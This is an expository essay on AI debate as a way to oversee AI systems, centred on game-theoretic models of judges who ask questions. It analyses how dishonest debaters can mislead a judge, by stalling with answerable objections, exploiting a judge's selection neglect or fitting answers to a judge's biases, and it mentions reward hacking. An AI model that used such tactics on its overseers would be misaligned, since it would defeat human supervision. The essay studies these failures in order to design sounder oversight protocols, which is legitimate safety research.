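# AI debate with an active judge: how questions and interjections change the game

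## The debate game and what a judge can do in it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people find too hard to answer or even check on their own. Two AI systems argue for their answers to the same question, and a judge, usually a human, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors, using the judge's verdict as the training signal.

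Most of the theory since then has assumed a silent judge, who reads the finished transcript and scores it. People who judge real debates also ask questions, demand evidence and decide when they have heard enough. A judge who does any of these things before the verdict is an active judge. Debaters have to anticipate what an active judge might do next, so how they should argue depends on how the game defines the judge.

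### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues start by considering tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to judge that criticism either. The first system therefore needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches something the person can judge.

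In this game, both systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following instructions in ordinary language, for example that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing. Each system tries to maximise its probability of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Unlike in a trial, nobody assigns the sides, so a system that thinks its opponent has the right answer can give the same one.

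Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and if the debate ended there, Bob would win. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns, seeing no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The debate doesn't end when the judge feels ready to decide. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about the passport, and just as sure of Alaska after Alice's objection.

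The debaters leave out most of the relevant considerations, such as Bali's beaches or how pleasant Alaska is in summer. Strong debaters follow a single line of argument, and one who abandons it halfway to propose Hawaii has in effect admitted that Bali is better than Alaska, and should lose. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur who could never find the best move can still count the score at the end. One game between strong players is evidence about all the games they might have played. Irving and colleagues also show that, with ideal debaters, even a judge capable only of quick computations could settle every problem in PSPACE, a large class of problems in complexity theory.

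The scheme rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that two well-trained debaters will both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether it holds depends on the judge as much as on the debaters. Bob's reply works only if the judge is willing to believe that a passport can arrive in two weeks, and Irving and colleagues worry that people may accept false statements that fit what they already think.

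### The game theory it needs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which two people each show a coin. The first wins both coins if the faces match, and the second wins them if they differ.

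A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Matching Pennies has an equilibrium in which each player shows heads at random half the time, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If both players simply picked a face, whoever was losing would switch, so those choices can't be an equilibrium.

In that equilibrium each player breaks even on average, so the value of the game is zero. John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is an average payoff that the first player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and that the opponent can prevent the first player from exceeding (University of Washington lecture notes). All equilibria of such a game give the first player this same average payoff. In other games, different equilibria can give different payoffs. Osborne (2005), in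 *Strategic and extensive games*, describes a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose B, 2 each if both choose C, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing C.

Debates unfold in time, so theorists model them in extensive form, as a tree of everything that could happen. At each branching point, one player chooses a move, represented by a branch, and each end point gives the payoffs. A strategy specifies a move for every point at which the player might have to choose. When players can see all earlier moves, one can usually solve the game by backward induction, which means finding the best last move, treating it as settled, finding the best move before it, and continuing back to the start.

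The holiday debate makes a small example. Suppose that it can contain only the moves described above, that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and that the judge believes in expedited passports. Bob moves last, and mentioning the two-week service wins him the game, so he mentions it. One step earlier Alice can raise the passport or let Bali stand, and she loses either way. Alaska against Bali is therefore worth −1 to the debater who said Alaska. Now let the debaters choose their answers at the same moment, knowing how the argument would go, with two identical answers counting as a draw. Alice's payoffs are these:

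| | Bob says Alaska | Bob says Bali |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says Alaska | 0 | −1 |
| Alice says Bali | 1 | 0 |

Each debater does better by answering Bali, whatever the other says, so the only equilibrium has both of them saying Bali. If the judge instead thinks expedited service is a myth, Alice's objection wins. The signs in the table then flip and both debaters say Alaska, even though the debaters and the facts about passports are the same.

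This toy debate also has both perfect and imperfect information. Information is perfect during the argument, when each debater knows every earlier move. It is imperfect when they choose answers simultaneously, because neither knows the other's choice. A game tree shows this by grouping the points that a player cannot tell apart into an information set. The player must plan the same move for every point in the set.

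The last ingredient is the chance move, a branching point where no one with a stake in the result chooses the branch, such as the deal in poker or a dice roll in backgammon. Players know the probabilities and care about their average payoff, so backward induction assigns this point the average value of its branches, weighted by probability. If a fair coin toss leads to an ending worth 1 or one worth −1, the position before the toss is worth 0.

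### A general definition of debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the proposal into a formal model. The model separates what a designer of debates can choose from what the designer has to accept, which is called the debate environment. The environment consists of a set of possible worlds with a probability for each, the possible questions and answers, a measure of how far each answer is from the truth, and a set of "experiments", which are low-effort and perhaps unreliable ways for the judge to learn something about the world. If the question is which restaurant to visit, an answer's distance from the truth could be how dissatisfied the diner would be there, and an experiment could be comparing two menus.

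The designer chooses the question, the legal answers, the language of the debate, which arguments are legal at each point, when the debate stops, which experiment follows, and how the debaters' payoffs depend on all this. The debate game then runs in seven steps.

1. Chance draws a world *w*, and both debaters see it, together with the question *q*.
2. The debaters simultaneously choose answers.
3. They take turns making arguments, each from the set that the rules allow at that point, until the transcript meets the stopping condition.
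4. The rules pick one experiment in the light of the transcript, and its result becomes available for scoring.
5. The debaters receive payoffs between −1 and 1 that add up to zero.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome of the debate, and a random draw breaks ties.
7. The distance between the outcome and the true answer is the debate error.

For a yes-or-no question the error is naturally 0 or 1. For a question about a quantity it can be anything in between.

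Kovařík and Carey solve the game in the same two stages as the holiday example. Once the world and the answers are fixed, the argument is a zero-sum game with perfect information, and it has a value. Debaters who expect optimal argument can replace the argument with that value and choose answers as if from a payoff table. This method assumes that both debaters know the world completely and hear every argument. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters who see only part of the world as a natural extension, which matters when the debate is about restaurants because the debaters might not know what the judge likes to eat.

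A debate is truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to the true answer. With an allowance for error ε, the outcome must lie within ε of the truth in every possible world and after every transcript that equilibrium play could produce:

$$\tau(q, o, w) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *o* is the outcome and τ is the distance from the truth. A weaker version requires only that the average error over worlds and transcripts be at most ε.

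The word "every" matters in this definition. If a judge awards both debaters zero whatever they say, neither can gain by changing anything, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, including those in which both give a wrong answer. This game has a value of zero, as the holiday debate does, so the value alone doesn't show whether the debaters' answers are true. The definition also covers only perfect play, which Irving and colleagues concede no practical system will reach. They say that behaviour near the optimum depends critically on the judge and the judge's instructions.

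Later theory has kept the same kind of test. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the answering system is right on almost all questions from a given distribution. A protocol can therefore fail completely on a few questions and still pass, whereas Kovařík and Carey's main definition allows only a small error on any question. Kovařík and Carey's results mostly concern feature debate, a simple model in which each argument reveals the value of one feature of the world.

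### What a judge can do

A judge in such a game can ask a question, check a fact, stop the debate, or decide it. The seven steps allow only the last three. The judge checks facts through the experiment in step 4, after the final argument, so the debaters can anticipate the check but cannot respond to its result. If the judge checked a claim halfway through, the debaters would have a new result to argue about.

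Stopping the debate is part of step 3. A designer can automate it by setting a number of rounds, but Kovařík and Carey note that it takes a judge to end a debate once nobody has anything relevant left to say, or to rule that a debater has merely rephrased an old point. Deciding covers steps 5 and 6. Instead of picking one of the two answers, the judge in Kovařík and Carey's account may disregard a debate that looks suspicious or uninformative.

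The game has no separate step for the judge to ask a question. The rules can still represent a question by limiting what the next speaker may say. For instance, after Alice's objection, the only legal replies might be ones about passport waiting times. This works if the judge always asks the same question after a given transcript, but not if the judge might or might not ask it and the debaters have to anticipate which will happen.

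### Three ways to model the judge

**The judge as part of the rules.** Kovařík and Carey prefer to treat the judge as part of the game's rules, although they say so only in a footnote and do not analyse the human judge in detail. They suggest treating the judge as a parameter *J*, which fixes the legal answers and arguments, the stopping condition, the choice of experiment and the payoffs. The environment and the language of the debate stay the same whoever judges. Changing the judge therefore changes the game, as with the two judges who disagreed about passports. This approach gives the judge no aims. It assumes that one can write the judge's behaviour down in advance as a function of the transcript, and that the debaters know that function or can learn it.

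Irving and colleagues modelled the judge this way in their one formal experiment. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge was a small neural network, which the researchers trained on random pixels and then froze while they computed near-optimal play against it. The network named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. The honest side's share fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The researchers chose not to train the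 judge alongside the debaters because doing so would require knowing the truth during the game, and debate is supposed to make that unnecessary.

A written instruction can play the same role. Under the judge's prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Alice wins a mathematical debate if her original final answer is correct, and Bob wins if it is not. Alice's solution counts as incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem that she doesn't prove. The prompt leaves the judge to decide which theorems are advanced, so two judges following it could apply the rule differently.

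**The judge as a chance player.** Kovařík and Carey mention in one sentence, among other possible extensions, that one could add a judge who asks questions and makes other interjections as a "chance" player with a fixed strategy. A chance player has no payoff, and the other players know the probabilities of its moves. The judge's questions then enter the game tree like dice rolls in backgammon, except that their probabilities may depend on what the debaters have said. The judge's question policy is the rule that gives these probabilities after each possible transcript. For example, a judge might respond to every claim about waiting times by asking for a source half the time and staying quiet the other half.

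This assumes that the judge reacts to the transcript but does not reason about the debaters' strategies, so the policy stays the same even if they discover a new trick. It also assumes that the debaters know the probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a human judge, who does not literally roll dice. Shoham and Leyton-Brown offer an interpretation of mixed strategies in which the probabilities can represent what everyone else expects a player to do. Under that interpretation, a question policy describes the debaters' shared and accurate expectations about a judge who may already know what to ask. The debaters are still the only players with payoffs, so the game between them is still zero-sum.

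A strategic judge is a player with a payoff, perhaps an accurate verdict with little effort, and chooses what to ask, what to check and when to stop with that payoff in mind. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models people who compare two chatbot answers and reward one. The judge in that model wants to pick the expert over the quack and has only an imperfect private signal of the truth. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), the judge chooses a strategy to minimise the probability of a wrong verdict.

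Treating the judge as a strategic player is the most demanding assumption, because the judge must now form beliefs about why a debater chose one argument over another. It also changes the formal game the most. When the judge is part of the rules or a chance player, the judge's ignorance of the world doesn't affect what the players know. A strategic judge is one of the players, so worlds that the judge cannot tell apart belong to one information set, and even the argument stage becomes a game of imperfect information. Because the judge adds a third payoff, von Neumann's theorem no longer guarantees a single value, and some equilibria may be much better for the judge than others.

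A model of a strategic judge must also specify when the judge chooses. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, the judge chooses a strategy first, and the debaters then play the game that results. This assumes that the judge can commit, meaning that it can announce a rule and keep to it even when breaking it would later benefit the judge. A judge that can't commit chooses each question during the debate, and the debaters will believe only those announcements that the judge would still want to honour when the time comes.

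## The judge as a chance player who asks questions

Kovařík and Carey suggested a judge who asks questions but did not analyse one. The construction below and every result in which the judge asks a question are therefore worked out here from their definitions, except where another source is named. The debaters know only the odds of each question, so they have to plan for questions that may never come.

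### Adding questions to the debate game

The new game changes only the third of Kovařík and Carey's seven steps, the one in which the debaters argue. That step now runs as follows.

1. A debater makes an argument, and the rules determine whether the judge may speak next.
2. If so, chance draws the judge's message, using the probabilities that the question policy gives for the transcript so far. One possible message is silence.
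3. The message joins the transcript, where both debaters can read it. A question also fixes who must reply and which replies are legal.
4. That debater replies, and the argument resumes until the transcript meets the stopping condition.

The question policy can depend on anything in the transcript, including the debaters' answers and the judge's earlier questions, but not on the world, which the judge doesn't see. The debaters' replies can depend on the world. For example, if the judge asks Bob for a source on two-week passports, he can give one only if it exists. Kovařík and Carey's debaters strictly alternate, so a question to the debater who has just spoken would break the order. The designer can fix this by giving the other debater a turn in which the only legal move is to pass.

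The judge has no payoff, so this is still a two-player zero-sum game. Once the world and the answers are fixed, it also still has perfect information, because both debaters see every question (a question hidden from one of them would change that). Backward induction therefore works as before, with one new kind of step. Let *V*(*h*) be the average payoff that debater 1 can expect after transcript *h* if both debaters argue optimally from then on. Where debater 1 moves, *V*(*h*) is the highest value that any legal argument leads to. Where debater 2 moves, it is the lowest. Where the judge moves, it is an average over the judge's possible messages *m*:

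$$V(h) = \sum_m \mu(m \mid h)\, V(h, m)$$

Here μ(*m* | *h*) is the probability of message *m* after transcript *h* under the question policy. Working backward to the start of the argument gives one value for each world and each pair of answers. The debaters use these values to choose their answers, as before.

*Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* (2019) proves that a two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, finite or not, has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, with or without chance moves. This equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, meaning that the strategies remain optimal from every point in the game tree onwards, even points that play never reaches. So the judge's random questions give the debaters no reason to randomise their arguments. The proof relies on the zero-sum condition, and Harris, Reny and Robson found a counterexample with three players,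 so the result may not hold if the judge also has a payoff.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025) use the same reduction in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. Their judge publicly commits to a rule that gives each debater's probability of winning for every pair of arguments. In each possible state of the world, the debaters then play a zero-sum game whose value is the probability that the first debater wins.

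The holiday debate shows what the averaging does. Suppose that the two-week passport service doesn't exist, so Alaska is the right answer. The judge believes Bob when he mentions the service, but asks him for a source with probability *p*. Bob has none, and if the judge asks, Alice wins. Alice's position just before the judge's move is worth

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

Bob makes the claim anyway, because otherwise he is certain to lose. If one debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, the game is worth 0.2 to the one who said Alaska when *p* = 0.6, so both debaters answer Alaska. When *p* = 0.4, it is worth −0.2 to that debater, so both answer Bali.

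### How this differs from a judge who is part of the rules

If the question policy always produces the same message after a given transcript, the chance player adds nothing, because the rules about legal arguments can have the same effect. A question that comes after the last argument and has only one truthful reply is much like the experiment in step 4, except that a chance player can pick the experiment at random, while in Kovařík and Carey's game the transcript fully determines it.

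A random question policy is equivalent to a secret lottery over fixed rules. Before the debate, the judge could randomly draw a complete plan that specifies what to ask after every possible transcript, and then follow it. Each plan is one value of Kovařík and Carey's judge parameter *J*. The debaters face the same odds as with a chance player, as long as they learn the plan only through the questions the judge asks.

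Debaters who see the judge's plan before they answer can adapt their answers to it. In the holiday debate, both say Alaska if they know that the judge will ask for a source, and Bali if they know that the judge won't. The judge then gets the right answer in 60% of debates at *p* = 0.6 and in 40% at *p* = 0.4. Debaters who don't know the plan must settle on one answer for both cases. At *p* = 0.6 they choose Alaska, so the judge always gets the right answer, but at *p* = 0.4 they choose Bali, so the judge never does. Keeping the plan secret therefore helps a judge who asks often enough and hurts one who doesn't.

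A language model acting as judge is close to a literal chance player. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) includes a prompt for such a judge. On each turn, the model either continues the debate, possibly with questions or feedback for particular debaters, or ends it and gives a probability for each answer. The prompt instructs it to use as few rounds as possible without losing much accuracy. Even with this goal in the prompt, the probability of each question given the transcript stays fixed as long as nobody retrains the model or changes the prompt. Debaters trained against this judge over many debates could learn those probabilities. They would have far fewer debates in which to learn a particular human judge's habits, and that person might change them.

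### Feature debate

A debate simple enough to solve by hand helps show when questions lead to true answers. In Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, the world is an endless list of features W₁, W₂, W₃, …, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is what value, also between 0 and 1, some function *f* of these features takes. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Each debater answers with a number, and the error is the distance between that number and the true value.

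The debate lasts *N* rounds. In each round, both debaters reveal the value of one feature that nobody has revealed yet. A random draw decides who goes first. The judge knows how probable every possible world is, updates correctly on the revealed values, and has the patience for 2*N* of them. The judge's final belief, written *f̂*, is the expected value of *f* given everything revealed. Debater 1, who answered *a*₁, receives

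$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and debater 2 receives the opposite. A debater thus does well by being closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent is. The debater with the higher answer tries to push the belief up and the other tries to push it down.

Suppose both debaters push the judge's belief as well as they can. Let *L* be the final belief when the debater pushing upwards speaks first, and *H* the final belief when that debater speaks second. Having the last word never hurts in this game, so *L* is at most *H*. The optimal answers are exactly the numbers from *L* to *H* (Kovařík and Carey, Lemma 8). Because a coin toss decides the order, the final belief will be *L* or *H* with equal probability, whichever debater gave the higher answer. Each debater therefore wants an answer with a small average distance to these two points. If *L* is 0.2 and *H* is 0.6, every answer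 from 0.2 to 0.6 has an average distance of 0.2, while an answer of 0.7 has an average distance of 0.3.

The worst error that optimal debaters can produce is the distance from the truth to *L* or to *H*, whichever is larger. Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9 states that a debate of *N* rounds is truth-promoting if the question depends on at most *N* features, since either debater can reveal all of them without help. The final belief then equals the truth whatever the opponent does, and so do *L* and *H*. Their Proposition 10 shows that for some questions that depend on *N* + 1 features, the error in the worst world is 1, the maximum. For others, the error averages ½ over all worlds, which is no better than always answering ½ to a yes-or-no question.

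### Questions about what is missing

Now suppose that *f* depends on *K* features, that the judge knows which ones, and that after the last round the judge always asks for up to *Q* of them that nobody has revealed. The debate is then truth-promoting whenever *N* + *Q* is at least *K*. An honest debater reveals *N* of the features that matter, which leaves at most *Q* for the judge to ask about. The opponent can't prevent this, so *L* and *H* both equal the truth, and the result follows from Lemma 8.

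A question gives the judge fewer features to take in than a round of debate does. If the answer depends on ten features, a silent judge needs ten rounds and has to take in 20 features, because the opponent can fill every turn with something irrelevant. With five rounds and five questions, the judge takes in 15. But a judge who knows which ten features matter could skip the debate and ask one truthful adviser for all ten. Debate is more useful when the judge can recognise a relevant fact but would not have known to ask for it.

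Suppose the judge might not ask a question. The debate is about whether W₁ and W₂ are both 1. Each feature is a fair coin toss, both are in fact 1, and each debater makes one argument. The debater trying to raise the judge's belief reveals W₁. The other reveals something irrelevant, such as W₃, because revealing W₂ would settle the question in the opponent's favour. A silent judge then knows that W₁ is 1 and thinks W₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge's belief ends at ½ whoever speaks first, so both debaters answer ½ although the truth is 1.

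Let the judge now ask for the missing feature with probability *p* after both arguments. The final belief becomes 1 with probability *p* and stays at ½ otherwise. The debaters can't improve these odds for themselves, and each wants an answer as close as possible, on average, to wherever the belief ends up. The number that minimises average distance is the median. For answers between ½ and 1, the average distance is

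$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This rises with *a* when *p* is below one half and falls when *p* is above it. The debaters therefore answer ½ if the judge asks less than half the time and 1 if the judge asks more than half the time. At exactly one half, every answer from ½ to 1 is optimal.

| Probability of asking | Average final belief | Debaters' answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
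| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At *p* = 0.6, the debaters give the true answer even in the 40% of debates when the judge never asks and ends up unsure. At *p* = 0.4, they answer ½ even when the judge asks and becomes certain of the truth. If either feature is 0, the debater pushing downwards reveals it, and both answer 0 with or without questions. So the debate is truth-promoting in all four worlds when *p* exceeds ½.

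The jump at one half comes from the payoffs, which are linear in distance. If the designer used squared distances instead, the debaters would answer with the average final belief, (1 + *p*)/2, and the error would shrink steadily as *p* rose. Squaring would lower the error from 0.5 to 0.3 for a judge who asks 40% of the time, but raise it from 0 to 0.2 for one who asks 60% of the time. Kovařík and Carey mention other payoff rules as a topic for further work, and a designer who expects the judge to ask questions has an extra reason to compare them.

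If several features are missing, the judge must ask for each one well over half the time for the true answer to be optimal. Suppose *m* features in a long "and" question remain hidden and the judge asks for each one independently with probability *p*. The belief reaches 1 only if the judge asks for all of them, which happens with probability *pᵐ*. The true answer is optimal only if *pᵐ* is at least one half, so *p* must be at least about 0.79 with three missing features and 0.93 with ten.

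### Three hard cases

Kovařík and Carey constructed three kinds of question on which feature debate does especially badly, each resembling a way that real debates fail. Letting the judge ask questions affects the three kinds very differently.

The first kind of question, a **conjunction**, asks whether *K* features are all 1. If they are, the honest debater has to reveal every one, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. With five rounds and ten features, each set by a fair coin flip, a silent judge ends up giving a true statement a probability of 1/32. Each question about a missing feature doubles this probability, so it reaches ½ after four questions and 1 after five.

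The judge could get the same result with one better question, by asking the debater with the lower answer to name a feature that is 0. If all ten features are 1, that debater has no truthful reply, and a sensible judge would conclude that no feature is 0. The judge in feature debate wouldn't, because this judge's belief changes only when someone reveals a feature, and a failure to reply reveals none.

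**Exclusive-or.** In the second kind, the answer is yes if an odd number of *K* features are 1. With fair coins, the last hidden feature is as likely to change the answer as to leave it alone, so a silent judge's belief stays at ½ until nothing is hidden. If five features are missing, the first four replies leave the belief at ½ and the fifth makes the judge certain. A judge who asks only when the next reply is likely to be informative would therefore never ask anything.

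Kovařík and Carey also describe a version in which the judge is always surprised. Each feature has only a small probability of being 1, but in this world they are all 1. After each revelation, the judge confidently expects no more 1s, and the next relevant feature flips this confident belief. Whoever speaks last wins, by revealing a relevant feature to flip the belief or an irrelevant one to keep it. *L* is then close to 0 and *H* close to 1, so nearly every answer is optimal.

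Suppose the judge asks for one more relevant feature at the end, when several remain hidden. If the judge always asks, nothing improves, because the last speaker expects the extra feature to flip the belief and so leaves it on the side opposite the one they want. If the judge asks half the time, the belief ends near 0 or near 1 with equal probability, whatever the debaters do. But this doesn't make the debate more truthful, because every answer is, on average, nearly the same distance from a belief decided by a coin toss.

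In feature debate with a silent judge, when the debaters give different optimal answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, the second speaker can expect to gain |*a*₁ − *a*₂|. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest a common-sense check: swap the debaters' places and see how much the payoffs change. A large change means that the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. In the surprising version of exclusive-or, a judge who asks with probability *p* multiplies the second speaker's advantage by |2*p* − 1|. When *p* is one half, the advantage vanishes and the debate passes the check, even though its worst possible error remains close to 1.

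The third kind, **stalling**, lets a dishonest debater waste time with objections that sound serious but have an answer. Kovařík and Carey build such an objection from two features. If the first is exactly 1, the value of *f* drops to 0, unless the second is also exactly 1. Both values are so improbable that the judge ignores them at the start. But once the dishonest debater reveals the first feature, the judge's belief falls to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the second. With enough such pairs, the dishonest debater can keep this up until the debate ends. In a harsher version, one objection takes several turns to answer.

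In a small case with two such pairs, the answer is 1 unless a problem has no fix. Here both problems are present and both have fixes, so the true answer is 1. Each debater makes one argument. If the honest debater speaks second, they can answer the opponent's objection with its fix, and the judge's belief ends at 1. If the honest debater speaks first, they can present one fix in advance, but the opponent then raises the other problem and the belief ends at 0. With a silent judge, *L* is 0 and *H* is 1, and every answer between them is optimal.

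Suppose that if an objection is unanswered at the end of a debate, the judge asks with probability *p* whether it has a fix. The belief now ends at 1 in every debate where the honest debater speaks second and in a fraction *p* of the others, which makes (1 + *p*)/2 of all debates. This is more than half for any *p* above 0, so the median final belief is 1, and 1 is the only optimal answer. Even a judge who rarely asks can defeat this kind of stalling, because the honest debater was already winning half the time. In the two-feature conjunction, the honest debater couldn't get the belief to 1 without the judge's help, so the judge had to ask more than half the time.

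### Larger claims

All three cases are hard partly because an argument in feature debate can reveal only one feature. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this and suggest letting debaters commit to larger claims. In their example, the debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater claims that a brown patch is the dog's ear. The other replies that it is a collar on a white cat. They go on until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the judge then inspects.

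A judge can use questions to narrow a disagreement to something it can check. Suppose two debaters disagree about the exclusive-or of 1,024 features. The judge asks both for the exclusive-or of each half. If they disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks a disputed half and splits it again. After ten splits, they disagree about a single feature, which the judge checks. Ordinary feature debate with a silent judge would need 1,024 rounds.

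In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show how general this saving is. They count how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only logarithmically with input size. If a circuit with *s* gates can compute the answer, log *s* + 3 bits are enough, or about 13 for a circuit of a thousand gates. They also prove that the number must grow at least logarithmically when the answer depends on every bit of the input.

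The human asks questions in the chance-player model, but some work on debate has the human answer them instead. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgement as an oracle, a function that returns yes or no for any question, and looks for debates that query it only a few times.

### When the judge doesn't know what to ask

So far, the judge has known which features matter. Now suppose the judge can recognize that a feature is relevant once someone reveals it, but has to pick questions at random from *M* hidden features. This assumption is a little awkward in feature debate, where the judge needs to know *f* to form a correct belief, but such a judge resembles a patient who understands a doctor's explanation without knowing what to ask.

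In the two-feature example, one random question finds the missing feature with probability 1/*M*. If *M* is 100, the final belief is ½ in 99% of debates and the debaters answer ½, as they would if the judge were silent. With *Q* different questions, the probability is *Q*/*M*, so the judge needs at least 51 questions before the true answer becomes the only optimal one. If five of the 100 features are relevant and missing, the judge needs 88. Random questions are almost useless when the answer depends on a few particular facts. The honest debater knows which facts are missing and could tell the judge what to ask, but feature debate doesn't allow this, and if it did, a dishonest debater could also suggest questions.

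Random questions do better against stalling, at least in theory. Any positive probability of asking about the fix makes the true answer optimal, so one question about a randomly chosen feature out of 100 is enough. But a debater who answers 1 when the opponent answers 0 then gains only 0.01 on average. Ideal debaters would act on a gain this small, but debaters in training might never learn to.

Random questions are also useful when many small pieces of evidence bear on the answer. Kovařík and Carey study debates in which each feature, such as one person's reply to a survey, is independent evidence for or against a claim. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the claim by some factor, whatever else the judge has heard. Each debater presents the strongest evidence for their own side, the order makes no difference, and the only optimal answer is the judge's resulting belief. This belief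 can be badly wrong if one side has a few strong arguments and the other has many weak ones.

Suppose the claim starts at even odds, 100 weak arguments each multiply the odds by 1.1, and three strong arguments each divide them by 3. All the evidence together makes the claim more than 99% likely. After three rounds, however, a silent judge has heard all three strong arguments and only three weak ones, and gives the claim about a 5% chance. If the judge then asks about the remaining features at random, every answer is a weak argument for the claim. After 32 more arguments, the judge considers the claim more likely than not, and further questions keep moving the belief towards the truth without the judge having to find one particular feature.

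Heckett and Conitzer use randomness for a similar purpose. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have tended to go with higher or lower productivity, and hears from two economists with opposite biases. Out of 200 historical periods, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. Asking each for four examples reveals nothing, because both can supply them. So the politician announces an arbitrary preference, such as for examples from countries with seven-letter names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. A judge who instead asked about one of the 200 periods at random would find support for the better-supported side 16% of the time and for the other side 4%. The politician announces the preference before the economists choose their examples, whereas a chance player can ask a question after the debaters have committed themselves.

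### Truthful replies and naive judges

These results assume that debaters answer the judge's questions truthfully. Kovařík and Carey justify truthful arguments by supposing that the opponent can point out a lie, after which the judge tests the claim and punishes the liar. This is less convincing for a reply to a question at the end of the debate, because the opponent has no turn left. The designer could add a turn, or the judge could check the reply directly, but in feature debate the judge can check only one feature per debate, so it could verify the reply to one question, not five. In the model, the debater must also give the feature that the judge asked for, whereas a debater using ordinary language can reply truthfully and still avoid the point.

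The judge must also start from the right probabilities. Kovařík and Carey propose studying biased judges by giving them a wrong initial distribution over worlds. In the two-feature example, a judge who thinks each feature has a 10% chance of being 1 ends at a belief of 0.1 without asking a question and 1 after asking. Full revelation corrects the bias, and the judge still has to ask more than half the time. When the judge asks less often, the debaters answer 0.1 instead of ½, so the bias increases the error.

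A more serious limitation is that the judge in feature debate treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. In the two-feature example, one debater reveals that W₁ is 1 and the other talks about W₃. If W₂ were 0, the second debater would have revealed it and won. A judge who considered this would conclude that W₂ is 1 without asking. Asking about W₂ helps in this example only because the judge ignores what the second debater's choice of argument implies. To make this inference, a judge must know that the debaters are competent and are arguing for different answers.

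Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, gives the judge the same weakness, which he calls selection neglect. His debaters choose between two answers one after the other, and the second sees the first's choice. They then present evidence over many rounds, and each piece makes the judge more confident in the answer it supports. In equilibrium with two debaters, both give the answer with slightly stronger evidence, whether it is true or false, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to believe the other one.

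## Public questions, private questions and random checks

Feature debate limits how many facts a judge can take in. Complexity theorists study the broader question of which problems a debate could settle if the judge can do only a modest amount of computation. In this setting, the judge's questions matter most when one debater can't see what the judge asked the other.

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by how much time or memory a computer needs as the problem's length *n* grows. A polynomial amount grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², and an exponential amount grows like 2ⁿ. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Each of the five classes below contains the ones listed before it.

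| Class | What a computer needs to settle the problem | Who can convince a polynomial-time judge |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Nobody has to |
| NP | Polynomial time, plus the right proof if the answer is yes | One adviser who supplies the proof |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, however long it takes | Two debaters, with a silent judge |
| EXP | Exponential time | Two debaters whom the judge questions privately |
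| NEXP | Exponential time, plus the right exponentially long proof if the answer is yes | Two advisers on the same side whom the judge questions separately |

### What a silent judge can settle

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Their example is counting the primes in a huge range. The judge can test whether any single number is prime, but it can't test every number in the range.

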